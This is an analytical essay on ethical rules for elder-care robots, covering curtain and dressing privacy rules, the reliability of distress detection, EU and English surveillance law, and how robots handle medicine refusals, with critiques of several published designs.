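Suppose the robot is dressing a resident on the ground floor. Her blouse is off, she is highly distressed, and she asks for the curtains to be opened.

1. The robot is dressing her on a low floor, so it must close the curtains (c).
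2. She has asked, is undressed and is highly distressed, so it must open them (o).
3. The robot cannot open and close the same curtains at the same time: ¬(o ∧ c).
4. Steps 1 and 2 together contradict step 3, so the robot cannot obey both rules.

Neither rule contains step 3, the fact that "open" and "close" exclude each other. Until someone adds it, the software treats the two as unrelated letters, and a program would give the robot both instructions. Once it is added, the program has contradictory premises, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Asked whether the robot must refuse, or whether it must explain, the program would answer yes both times. It therefore needs to check for a contradiction before it uses any answer.

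The rules can clash even when the resident isn't distressed. If she already has a blouse and skirt on and the robot is adding a cardigan, she probably counts as dressed. If she then asks the robot to open the curtains, the original rule requires it to open them, while the dressing rule requires it to close them. On a low floor, the rules therefore clash whenever a user asks for the curtains to be opened during dressing and is either dressed or highly distressed.

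The phrase "when dressing the user" can be read in two ways. If it refers only to the moment when dressing begins, the robot would close the curtains, complete that duty, and later open them at her request. This removes the contradiction, but the curtains would then be open for the rest of the dressing, which the rule was presumably meant to prevent. If the duty lasts until she is dressed, the contradiction remains.

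Adding an exception to the dressing rule would resolve the conflict. Townsend and colleagues let high distress override privacy in the original rule, so they might well do the same here. The resident with the cardigan needs a different exception, for a user who is already adequately dressed and wants daylight. Logical analysis can identify where the two rules conflict, but people have to decide which should take priority.

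### Undress and distress as matters of degree

In the formula, a resident is either dressed or not, and either highly distressed or not. Assadi and Inverardi think this is too crude for ethical decisions, so they use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. They also replace "unless" with a series of tests. The robot first checks whether the resident is dressed, and if she is, it opens the curtains. If she is not, it checks whether she is highly distressed. It opens the curtains if she is and keeps them closed if she is not.

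When the user has asked, these tests move the curtains in the same way as the table above. The order matters because the robot acts on the first test that succeeds. If the series began with "if the user asks, open the curtains", the robot would never reach the exceptions. Assadi and Inverardi avoid this by testing the user's clothing first, but their printed procedure contains no test for a request, which they mention only in the surrounding text. If an engineer ran the procedure on a timer, the robot would open every dressed resident's curtains without being asked, even at midnight.

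In their example, a user is wearing one sock and a hat. Each kind of garment has a score for how much it counts towards being dressed, and she has set the threshold for being dressed at 0.8. The sock scores 0.12 and the hat 0.11, for a total of 0.23, so she counts as undressed. A second sock would not raise the total, because only the highest score for each kind of garment counts.

The robot then calculates her distress from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each measurement can belong partly to more than one level, so a heart rate might be somewhat medium and somewhat high. Each of the 81 combinations of age group and levels corresponds to low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress. The robot averages these values, giving more weight to the combinations that best fit her measurements. Assadi and Inverardi give an example result of 0.635, which is above their cut-off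 of 0.6. If the user in the sock and hat had this score, the robot would open the curtains.

The cut-off for "highly distressed" is lower than the name suggests. Assadi and Inverardi judge from the areas in a chart that high distress dominates above 0.6. But if only medium and high distress contribute to the weighted average, a score of 0.635 gives medium distress 55% of the weight and high distress 45%. At 0.6, high distress has only a third of the weight. A designer who wanted high distress to outweigh medium would need a cut-off of 0.65, and the robot would then refuse the user in the example.

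Fuzzy logic also leaves a sharp boundary at the end, since the robot must either open the curtains or not. The robot treats scores of 0.59 and 0.61 in opposite ways, although no carer could tell the two users apart. The advantage is that designers can see and move the boundary. Whether pulse and temperature can reveal distress at all is a separate sensing problem.

The clothing calculation also has a flaw. The algorithm adds only distinct scores, so two kinds of garment with the same score appear to count once. If a user gave tops and trousers 0.45 each, her total in a blouse and trousers would be 0.45 instead of 0.9, and the robot would treat her as undressed. Assadi and Inverardi present the method as a worked case study and report no trial on a robot, which would probably have exposed the error quickly.

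### Nine rules for an exercise robot

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, take the next step and run rules of this kind alongside a robot's ordinary software. Their design scenario is a humanoid in a rehabilitation centre that guides patients with diabetes through exercises and a strict diet. It has nine rules:

- Three cover the start of a session. The robot greets the patient in their own language and closes the door if they care about privacy. If the room is too warm, it should ask permission to keep the door open. If the patient refuses, it closes the door and alerts a nurse instead of starting the session.
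- Two cover the exercise itself, including when to encourage a patient, when to ask what they want, and when to stop and alert a nurse.
- Two apply at any time. The robot shares a patient's data only with consent and with authorised people. It explains why a patient can't eat between meals, unless their glucose is low, in which case it gives them a snack that fits the diet and informs the nurse.
- Two cover meals, including whether to wake a sleeping patient and what to do if a patient wants food outside the diet.

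The last of these rules also has an exception for distress. If the patient is particularly distressed, the robot brings different food that the diet still allows. This exception is better designed than the one in the curtain rule, because it gives the patient something closer to what they want while still serving the rule's purpose.

The software that enforces the rules is separate from the software that plans the robot's work. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions that the rules can use, such as "too warm" for 26°C or more. The enforcer checks these conditions against a formal model of the rules, which follows the logic of Troquard and colleagues, and works out the robot's obligations. An executor turns the obligations into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned. Before switching tasks, the robot has to reach a stable state where it is safe to switch. A dressing robot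 would need the same precaution, since it shouldn't let go of a half-fitted sleeve to attend to the curtains.

Because the rules are separate, staff with the right expertise can change them without rewriting the rest of the robot's software. The model also includes a condition that the robot must never be required to open and close a door at the same time. The curtain formula lacks this kind of fact, which the developers can use to find contradictions before the robot runs.

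De Sanctis and colleagues consider a robot to be in an ethically acceptable state when none of its rules requires action, provided that the set of rules is complete. They accept that a robot with an incomplete set can behave unacceptably. For example, if the curtain rule were the only rule, the enforcer would have nothing to correct when the resident undresses beside open curtains.

### What the tests showed

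De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases with random conditions, such as a warm room or a sleeping patient, and worked out beforehand what the rules required in each. The enforcer gave the expected answer every time. The whole process took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, a delay no patient would notice. The test program ran on a small wheeled robot but simulated both the sensing and the actions. The enforcer ran on a separate computer.

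They also tested artificial sets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each basic rule and each exception as one clause. The time to evaluate the model grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The nine rules contain only 23 clauses, so speed is unlikely to be a problem for a care robot unless its designers write far more exceptions.

The perfect score shows that the software applied the rules correctly, not that the rules make sense. As printed, the last exception to the rule for starting a session has the robot do nothing if it has not asked permission to keep the door open. Under the paper's order of priority, a robot in a warm room with a privacy-minded patient would therefore ask permission only if it had already asked. This is probably a wording error, and the code may be different. But if the expected answers came from the same faulty rule, the software could pass every test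 and still never ask.

The order of exceptions also matters in the exercise rule. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do, and if they also have physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Each exception applies only if the previous ones do, so a robot following the rule literally would show the next exercise to a patient who finishes every repetition but hurts a shoulder.

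De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would respond in proportion and avoid unnecessary interruptions. They say the robot's main program, outside these rules, should deal with severe physical problems. That may be reasonable for an obvious emergency, but it leaves out the patient who finishes the exercise despite a moderate injury. An exception for pain should arguably apply however many repetitions the patient has done.

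A physiotherapist might have raised this, but the four experts who reviewed the rules were all academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC methods. They did improve the rules, with one proposing the rule for patients who complain of tiredness and others refining the wording about the warm room. They also disagreed about whether refusing to share data without consent protects autonomy or simply follows the law. No patients or care staff took part, although they are the most likely to know how a session goes wrong.

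De Sanctis and colleagues implemented the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. In the demonstration, ARI displayed an exercise and asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue, as the rule required. The system is a working prototype that has not been tried with patients. The version on ARI could not yet handle time limits, so the rule's one-minute rest existed only in the formal model.

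## Sensing undress and distress

When Troquard and colleagues ran the curtain rule, they typed in whether the user was dressed and whether she was highly distressed. A robot in a bedroom has to sense both. It must look at a resident to tell that she is undressed before it can hide her from the neighbours, and it must watch her face, listen to her voice or read her pulse to judge her distress. The original rule's privacy scores cover only the view of people outside the window and leave out the robot's own.

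A passer-by may glimpse the resident for a second and can't replay it, whereas a camera may record her every morning for years. The harm depends largely on where the data goes and who can look at it. Townsend and colleagues allow for this when they cite "contextual integrity" and note that privacy may depend on the relationship, the event, the time and the place. A care worker who helps a resident out of the bath doesn't wrong her by seeing her naked, but a technician who saw the same view on a screen would, however discreet the technician was.

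### What each method exposes

The comparison below follows from how the devices work, not from a trial in care homes.

| Method | Undress | Distress | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | fairly direct | from face and posture | her body, her belongings and anyone else in the room |
| Depth sensor | poor | from movement only | her outline and movements |
| Thermal camera | possible | weak | a heat image of her body |
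| Wearable | none | from pulse and similar readings | a continuous record of her health |
| Microphone | only if she mentions it | from words and tone | her conversations, and those of roommates and visitors |
| Asking her | good, if she knows and can answer | good, if she can answer | her answer |

A depth sensor measures how far away each point in the room is, so its picture has shape but no colour. It could be a suitable private alternative to a camera for detecting falls, but it can't detect undress as the curtain rule requires, because a close-fitting vest and a bare back have almost the same shape. A thermal camera has a better chance, because bare skin tends to look warmer than clothing, but it would form an image of the resident's uncovered skin, and any sensor that detects undress has to capture some information about it.

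A smart watch takes no images, but it cannot detect whether someone is dressed. *Research status of elderly-care robots and safe human-robot interaction methods* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) points out that wearable sensors need correct placement, which is hard to ensure when frail older people put them on themselves. A working watch still reveals a good deal over time, such as who was awake and agitated at three in the morning.

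Systems that claim to recognise emotion often combine several sources of data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, lists facial expression, gait and posture, the content and pitch of speech, written text, and bodily signals such as heart rate, skin temperature and breathing (EPIC, 2024). Adding sources may improve the guess, but it also means recording more about the resident.

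Asking a resident whether she is dressed is the method that exposes her least. The robot could say, "Are you dressed? People may be able to see in." This fails if she has forgotten that her blouse is off or can't follow the question. Zhao and colleagues note that declining language, movement and emotional expression make it harder for frail older people to convey what care they want. The same decline makes their faces and voices harder to read, so detectors that rely on these often work poorly for the residents who can't answer a question.

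Townsend and colleagues' remote support team can talk to the resident and may also check the robot's mechanical condition from time to time. Voice-only calls protect her privacy during a conversation, but a technician who wants to know why an arm has jammed may prefer to look through the camera. The designers should block remote access to the camera while she is undressed, or let her block the camera with a shutter she can see. Stored recordings are worse than live viewing in one respect, because nobody can tell her at the time who will eventually watch them.

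### A robot with "ethical sensing"

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, asked care professionals what a care robot should monitor. Their prototype, Dori, is for frail people living at home. It looks like a teddy bear and carries a camera, a laser scanner, a microphone and a medicine dispenser. The researchers held group interviews with 25 nurses and other medical staff and 22 care workers, who saw photos and videos of care robots and answered questions on their phones. They did not interview any older people. They also assumed that an older person's goals would match the family's, so the study leaves out many of the conflicts a care robot will encounter.

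In the first dilemma, Mr A has nearly fallen twice, so he leaves the bathroom door open and lets the robot monitor him, but he doesn't want it to watch him undress. Participants answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the two groups really agreed.

| Question, and what a high score means | Care workers | Medical staff | p-value |
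|---|---|---|---|
| Is the robot's observation closer to treatment (7) or to a loss of dignity (1)? | 6.05 | 4.88 | 0.036 |
| Does filming by a robot leave dignity intact (7)? | 5.23 | 3.96 | 0.054 |
| Should older people or guardians be able to change the privacy settings (7)? | 4.86 | 5.08 | 0.741 |
| Should the robot stop filming at once when told to (7)? | 3.82 | 5.28 | 0.018 |
| Does detecting falls matter more than dignity or privacy (7)? | 6.41 | 5.48 | 0.046 |
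| Is it acceptable to tell the family about bowel movements and health (7)? | 5.82 | 4.72 | 0.047 |

Care workers were more willing to let the robot watch, and the clearest disagreement was over an order to stop filming. Kim and colleagues conclude that care workers thought the robot should not stop immediately. But the care workers' average score of 3.82 is just below the midpoint of 4, and a divided group could equally produce that score. The filming question was also leading, since it began with a reminder that the robot is not a person. With six comparisons and no p-value below 0.018, chance may explain some of the differences. None of the six questions was directly about whether the robot should watch Mr A undress.

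In the second dilemma, Mr K ignores reminders about his lunchtime medicine because it makes him sleepy. Care workers and medical staff hardly differed. Both groups leaned against having the robot give up at the first refusal (3.09 and 3.20 respectively) and towards having it stop after about three attempts (4.82 and 4.80).

Kim and colleagues address Mr A's problem by analysing the positions of his joints instead of his picture. Software finds 33 points on the body in each camera frame, and Dori uses 17 of them, including the shoulders, hips and knees. It compares each point's position with its average over the previous four frames and counts a change above a set threshold as movement. It then fits a jointed model of a person to the points. In one test, a hip angle of about 70 degrees in the wrong direction distinguished a sudden fall from sitting down. Users can set Dori to record only that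 an event such as a fall occurred, without storing any images.

Keeping only the coordinates of Mr A's joints protects his privacy, because nobody can leak a photograph that the robot never kept. But the camera has to see him before the software can find his joints, and while monitoring him Dori keeps turning so that his pelvis stays in the centre of the frame. He might still feel watched while undressing in his bathroom, even if he knows that Dori keeps only coordinates. Dori also relies on Google's speech service and on Papago, a translation service, so Mr A's words may leave the house even if his image doesn't.

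Dori's method protects privacy by keeping only joint positions, which don't show whether a resident is dressed. The curtain rule's undress exception depends on that information, so a designer can't adopt the method and keep the exception as written.

Kim and colleagues based Dori's ethical settings on the care workers' answers because the robot takes over part of their work. Those answers are a reasonable guide to how to do the work well, but a weaker one for deciding how much of his body a man must show. Using them also meant adopting the preferences of the group that was more comfortable with filming.

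If a user says "Turn off the camera", Dori explains why monitoring is necessary and asks again. It stops the camera after a second "no". But when Dori is performing a specific task for a caregiver, it may check up to three times, a number the researchers took from the answers about medicine. A second reminder about a pill causes Mr K some annoyance, but the camera keeps watching Mr A while Dori asks him again. If monitoring for falls counts as a caregiver's task, Mr A could be half undressed when he refuses for the third time. Dori should turn the camera off first and explain afterwards.

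### Reading distress in an older person

Kim and colleagues tested whether Dori could recognise poses, not feelings, and Assadi and Inverardi reported no trial of their distress score. Neither project therefore provides an error rate for detecting distress, the condition under which the curtain rule overrides the resident's privacy.

*Recital 44* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of AI systems that infer emotions. Emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. The recital lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability among the systems' main shortcomings.

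All three problems are likely to be worse when a care-home resident is being dressed. A detector lacks specificity if it gives the same response to different states. A resident forcing a stiff shoulder into a sleeve may grimace, breathe hard and have a fast pulse because she is in pain, frightened or just making an effort. A detector generalises if it works on people unlike those in its training data. One trained on younger actors' faces may misread someone whose illness has stiffened her face, or whose dementia has changed how she shows fear. It may also miss the resident who goes quiet when upset. A carer who has known her for a year can recognise this, partly by comparing her with how she was the day before.

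A care home considering such a system should ask the supplier for test results from people with dementia, preferably recorded while someone was dressing them. It should also ask for separate error rates for distressed and calm residents, because a system can have high overall accuracy and still often miss distress.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1,000 undressed residents ask for the curtains to be opened, and 50 of them (5%) are highly distressed. Suppose also that a detector is right 90% of the time, both for residents who are highly distressed and for those who are not. These figures are illustrative, and 90% may well be too high.

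| | Highly distressed | Not highly distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector finds 45 of the 50 distressed residents. It also raises a false alarm for 10% of the other 950, which is 95 people. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, are therefore true. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are far more calm residents than distressed ones.

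Under the original curtain rule, the robot would open the curtains for 140 residents and refuse 860. It would open them for about two-thirds of the 140 only because the detector had wrongly judged them distressed. The 860 would include five distressed residents whom the detector missed, even though the exception exists for residents in distress.

Whether the 95 false alarms do harm depends on one's view of the undress exception. If Townsend and colleagues are right to put privacy first, the robot has exposed 95 people without relieving any severe distress. If a competent resident's calm request should succeed, the robot has done the right thing for many of the 95 by accident and wrongly refused most of the 855.

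Catching more of the distressed residents would barely raise the share of alarms that are true. Even if the detector found all 50, that share would be only 34%. The detector has to mistake fewer calm residents for distressed ones. For half its alarms to be true, it would have to be right about 95.3% of calm residents, and for nine in ten to be true, about 99.5%. A designer could reduce these mistakes enough by raising the cut-off on a fuzzy distress score, but the detector would then miss more distressed residents.

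The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common distress is. If 20% of the residents were highly distressed, 69% of the same detector's alarms would be true. If a supplier tested it on equal numbers of distressed and calm people, 90% would be true. The supplier could report that figure honestly, but a home where few residents are highly distressed would still find most alarms false.

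The mistakes would also fall unevenly across residents. A detector that misreads one woman's resting expression as misery will probably do so every morning, so an average accuracy of 90% could mean near-perfect results for most residents and constant errors for a few.

A detector like this could still be useful if its alarm led to something less intrusive than opening the curtains. Sending a carer straight in would reach 45 residents who may have needed help, but it would also send an uninvited visitor to 95 who were calm and undressed. If the robot only offers to call someone, as in the reordered curtain rule, a false alarm takes a few seconds of a calm resident's time. The robot would also have less reason to measure distress continuously, because the curtains would no longer depend on the score.

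### European rules on emotion recognition

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as data about the face, body or behaviour. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, emotions include sadness, anger, embarrassment and shame, but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. Detecting an obvious expression, gesture or movement is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

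A distress detector is therefore very probably covered by the definition, while a pain detector may not be, even if both analyse the same grimace. A robot that fetches a carer whenever it hears a shout could fall outside the definition if it doesn't classify the shout as fear. The word "intentions" is a problem for designers who want to respect dissent, because software that interprets a turned head as a refusal is arguably inferring an intention. Software that recognises the spoken word "no" seems less likely to be covered.

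A resident's room is also a care worker's workplace. EPIC quotes the EU AI Act's ban on using AI to infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", which has applied since 2 February 2025. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, as Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* noted before the Act's adoption. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that deployers need safeguards to prevent the detection of workers' emotional states. A microphone that scores distress in the whole room would also score the care worker's voice, so the system has to distinguish the resident from the care worker or switch off when staff come in.

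Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have also had to inform the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. In a care home, that organisation will usually be the home. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the organisation must inform people by the time they first interact with the system or come within its reach. One explanation on the first day might meet that deadline, but a home should repeat it for residents who forget. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, warns in its *EU AI Act update* that giving notice does not by itself make the use lawful.

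Where the Act doesn't ban emotion recognition, it treats it as high-risk, which brings heavier duties on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, these duties apply to emotion recognition from 2 December 2027. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, they apply from 2 August 2028.

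The high-risk duties largely do not apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private care home could therefore buy a distress-detecting robot from a line already on sale in November 2027 and use it for years without those duties applying. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The workplace ban applies to both old and new systems.

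### Surveillance and data in English care homes

The AI Act is not part of English law, so a home in England must look mainly to data-protection law and the Care Quality Commission (CQC). The CQC's *Using surveillance in your care service*, last updated in August 2025, covers cameras and microphones. It treats surveillance for safety or wellbeing as part of a person's care, so the care regulations apply, including the duty to protect dignity. Providers must tell everyone affected and may need their consent.

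Covert surveillance, which uses hidden devices that people don't know about, is likely to be appropriate only in rare circumstances and for a short time. The camera in a companion robot such as Dori isn't exactly hidden, since staff and relatives know about it. But a resident with dementia who takes Dori for a teddy bear is effectively unaware of the camera, and a notice in the entrance hall won't change that.

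CQC also describes what its inspectors look for when a home uses recording equipment. For a private room, they expect the provider to have:

- completed a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the purpose, necessity and risks of the recording, and consulted the Information Commissioner's Office where the risk is high
- considered less intrusive methods
- documented consent, making clear that nobody will lose out by refusing, and reviewed it regularly
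- documented a best-interests decision for anyone who lacks the capacity to consent
- encrypted the recordings and kept a trail of who has looked at them
- told staff and visitors as well as residents

The requirement to consider less intrusive methods is a serious obstacle for the curtain robot. A home would have to explain why the robot needs a camera to check whether a resident is dressed when it could ask her, and there is hardly any good explanation if she can answer. If she can't, the home could fit a net curtain or have a carer open the curtains after dressing her. Both options look easier to defend than daily images of her undressed.

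Data-protection law supports the same conclusion. The General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart limit organisations to the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and give health data extra protection. To follow the curtain rule, the robot needs to know only whether the resident is dressed, and only for a few seconds. A home that stores the picture the robot used to determine this needs a separate reason for keeping it.

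Once a recording exists, the home no longer fully controls who sees it. CQC inspectors have legal powers to view, copy or seize CCTV recordings, and they share images of abuse with the police. These powers can protect residents, and a home that keeps no images may find it harder to establish what happened after a complaint of rough handling. For the curtains, though, a written log would probably be enough. The robot could note the time, the resident's request, its own question, her reply and what it did, and a manager could check the log without seeing her undressed.

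## A resident refuses medicine

Unlike in the curtain scenario, here the resident is the one refusing, and respecting her answer may do her far more harm than an open curtain would. Robots can already help people keep up with their medicine. ElliQ, a companion robot, can keep track of a user's medicines and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. Designers agree much less about what a robot should do after someone says no.

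### A decision ladder for insulin and vitamins

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) describes a design scenario in which a "carebot" reminds people to take their medicine or gives it to them, in a private home or a care home. Some of the team also worked on the curtain rule. In the scenario, a timer goes off, the robot announces the medicine, and the person refuses it. Accepting the refusal respects her autonomy but may harm her. The paper bases the robot's response on whether the medicine is critical. Insulin is critical for someone with diabetes, whose health may suffer badly without it, but a vitamin tablet isn't, because missing it does little harm in the short term.

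They map the robot's choice on a decision ladder, a diagram of how people reach decisions at work. It draws on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is automatic, rule-based behaviour follows stored rules, and knowledge-based behaviour involves comparing options and predicting their consequences when experience isn't enough.

The left side of the ladder goes up. The timer sounds, and the robot works out that a medicine is due, tells the resident, registers her refusal and checks whether the medicine is critical. At the top, somebody predicts what each option would lead to and chooses between preventing harm and respecting autonomy. The right side goes down, turning that choice into a target, then tasks, then movements. Townsend and colleagues draw two ways down instead of the usual one, one for each goal, and then four once they add urgency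 and repeated refusals.

In their view, current machines can manage the skill and rule levels, but people have to do the thinking at the top level. This division is useful because it shows a design team which step needs human judgement. But people make that judgement in advance, so at the bedside the robot goes straight from "critical medicine refused" to a stored answer, and nobody considers why this resident is refusing today.

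Townsend and colleagues want to get the answer by interviewing stakeholders, who would be asked to use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which means choosing rules without knowing which position one will occupy. A nurse who might turn out to be the patient could well think differently about insulin given against someone's will. However, the paper leaves this consultation to future work, so nobody was consulted about the medicine rules. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists had recommended the "unless" format, but their advice concerned how to write rules, not what to do about a refusal. The paper includes patients when it first describes the consultation, but later lists the stakeholders for this scenario as doctors, nurses and carers.

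### What urgency changes

The ladder produces four rules for what the robot does after a refusal:

| Medicine | Circumstances | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | high urgency, such as an asthma inhaler | give it and call support immediately |
| Critical | moderate or low urgency, such as an antibiotic | wait two hours, then give it and call support |
| Not critical | fewer than ten refusals in a row | don't give it, and count the refusal |
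| Not critical | ten refusals in a row | call support and restart the count |

The two-hour wait is an exception (a "defeater") to the rule for urgent critical medicines, and the call after ten refusals is one to the rule for non-critical medicines.

Urgency affects only how soon the robot acts. The robot never accepts a resident's refusal of a critical medicine as final, however calm and well informed she is, so in practice the rules respect her autonomy only over things like vitamins. The rules are based on the medicine and the timing, and don't take into account her mental capacity or her reasons for refusing.

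"Give it" is also dangerously vague. If it means offering the inhaler again, the rule is mild and should be worded "offer it again". If it means putting medicine into someone who has refused it, the robot would have to use force or deception. In England, nobody may normally treat a competent adult who refuses, even if she may die as a result.

The code that Townsend and colleagues print differs from their English rules in three ways:

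- In English, a critical medicine of moderate urgency waits two hours. The code allows the longer time only when urgency is *below* medium, so the robot would have to give a medium-urgency antibiotic within one minute.
- The English rule tells the robot to stand off for two hours first. The code says "within" two hours, so the robot could give the medicine straight away.
- The English rule forbids giving a refused vitamin. The code only adds one to a counter, so it wouldn't stop another part of the software from giving the tablet.

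These are easy to correct, but the first would cost a resident nearly all the time she had to change her mind.

The ten-refusal limit is harder to defend. The accompanying text says that the medicine then "needs to be given by a support team", although the rule only requires the robot to call or advise that team. If a resident had refused vitamins ten times, a sensible nurse would probably ask the doctor whether the resident still needed them.

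A fixed "critical" label can also be wrong. A resident who refuses insulin may not have eaten breakfast, and insulin without food can push her blood sugar dangerously low. The paper accepts that preventing a minor harm may not justify a grave infringement of autonomy. But a robot can't apply that caution if its only information is a "critical" label set when the prescription began.

### Learning a principle from judged refusals

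Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, started from particular cases instead of rules. They asked what ethicists think a health worker should do about a given refusal, and had a program find a principle that fits those judgments. The practice of deriving rules for care robots from cases began with this work.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe MedEthEx, a prototype that advises health workers. A competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and the worker can either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores both actions on three duties:

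| Score | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | allows severe harm | loses a large improvement in quality of life | not used |
| −1 | allows some harm | loses some improvement | tries again to change the patient's mind |
| 0 | no effect | no effect | not used |
| +1 | prevents some harm | brings some improvement | accepts a decision that may not be fully autonomous |
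| +2 | prevents severe harm | brings a large improvement | accepts a fully autonomous decision |

A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands its consequences and is free enough from outside pressures, such as lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain, drug effects or irrational fear. The scale has no −2 for autonomy because forcing treatment on someone is never one of the program's options.

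In the first training case, a man refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medicine. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that is likely to kill him. Accepting his refusal scores −2 for harm and +2 for autonomy, while trying again scores +2 and −1. Trying again has the higher total, +1 against 0, but the ethical verdict is to accept his refusal, because a competent adult should control what happens to his body.

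Anderson and colleagues' program looks for combinations of minimum differences rather than adding up points, because they found that fixed weights could not capture how the duties relate. It learned from four of the 18 possible cases, each paired with a reversed copy in which the wrong action came first. The principle it found was that a health worker should challenge a refusal if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or lose a large benefit.

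This protects the man refusing the antibiotic by only one point. If the health worker doubts that his decision is fully autonomous, accepting it scores +1 instead of +2, and the principle now supports trying again. The program can't tell whether he is refusing out of settled faith or a passing fear of tablets. A person has to make that judgement, the most difficult part of the decision, and enter the answer. The team also drew its verdicts from a small group: the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, through their published views, and its own ethicist.

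### How the program generalises

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) explains step by step the learning procedure of a later program, which ethicists can use in any field. The paper's numbers come from the example of a car that may take control from its driver, but the method is the same for medicine.

1. A driver steers round an object into a clear lane, and the ethicist says that the car should leave him alone. Leaving him alone scores 1 for avoiding a collision, −1 for staying in lane and 1 for autonomy. Taking control scores 1, −1 and −1. The differences are 0, 0 and 2.
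2. The program reverses the case to get an example of a wrong choice, with differences of 0, 0 and −2.
3. It begins with a principle so loose that it approves both, requiring only that each difference be at least −2.
4. It raises these minimums until the principle rejects the wrong choice. A minimum of −1 for autonomy is enough.
5. In a second case, a driver keeps drifting out of his lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take control. The differences are now 0, 2 and −2, which the principle wrongly rejects.
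6. The program therefore adds an alternative. An action is preferable if it is at least 1 point better on staying in lane, or if it is no more than 1 point worse on both lane and autonomy.

The program makes the principle no stricter than the examples require, so the principle also covers situations that nobody has judged. For the same reason, it is loose where there are few examples. If a team gave the program ten refusals, all by confident, articulate people, the resulting principle would be untested on a resident who refuses by shutting her mouth.

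The program is arguably most useful when it finds a contradiction. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, it prompts the ethicist to add a missing feature or use a finer scale. A nurse may feel sure that two refusals differ without being able to say why, and the prompt would make her look for the reason.

### From an adviser to a robot

The Andersons reused the medical principle in EthEl, a prototype that reminds a person to take medicine and decides when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The overseer enters the time the dose is due, the most harm that missing it could cause, how many hours that harm would take to occur, the most good the dose could do, and how soon that benefit would be lost. The robot's estimate of harm then rises with time. It reminds the person, and later notifies the overseer, when doing so is better than doing nothing according to the principle.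 A popular account in Scientific American describes a robot that can choose whether and when to keep reminding a patient, or accept the patient's decision.

A gradual rise in harm is better than a fixed two-hour wait because it can be matched to the particular medicine. But none of these inputs includes the person's reason for refusing, and the original principle depends on whether the refusal was autonomous. Unless someone makes that judgement, EthEl can call at the right time and still treat a religious objection the same way as forgetfulness.

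The robot's later scores treat reporting as a serious intrusion. In one example from slides hosted by Internet2 (2017), reminding scores 0 on respect for autonomy, warning scores −1 and notifying someone scores −2. The program ranks reminding first, and it is the only one of six possible actions that meets the robot's commitments. Under Townsend and colleagues' rules, the robot calls support, and this doesn't count as a loss to the person. The Andersons' scores are more realistic, because a report can prompt a worried daughter to visit or lead a doctor to question whether someone can live alone.

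Anderson and Anderson tested the principles their program had learned by asking five ethicists, but no patients, to each answer 28 questions across four fields, including medication reminders. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. This is encouraging, but the figure is inflated because 60% of the questions came from cases used to train the program and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without her, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%.

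The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again after a patient refuses treatment, and EthEl's principle came from this dilemma. The Andersons also hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. By that standard, a robot can safely decide when to remind someone, but it should probably leave contested refusals to people. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later put the approach into a simulated robot and a real one for the care of older people.

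### Putting autonomy first

ACCOMPANY, a European research project, took a different route. It adapted Care-O-bot, a wheeled robot that can fetch objects and give reminders, as a companion for frail older people who live at home and can make their own decisions. The robot was a prototype that older people tried for short periods in an experimental smart home. The project's ethicists named six values for its design:

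- autonomy, or setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them
- independence, or acting on those choices without needing other people's permission, help or resources
- enablement, or having the means to carry them out
- safety, or being able to avoid pain and harm
- privacy, or being able to pursue one's goals unobserved
- social connectedness, or regular contact with people one chooses to see

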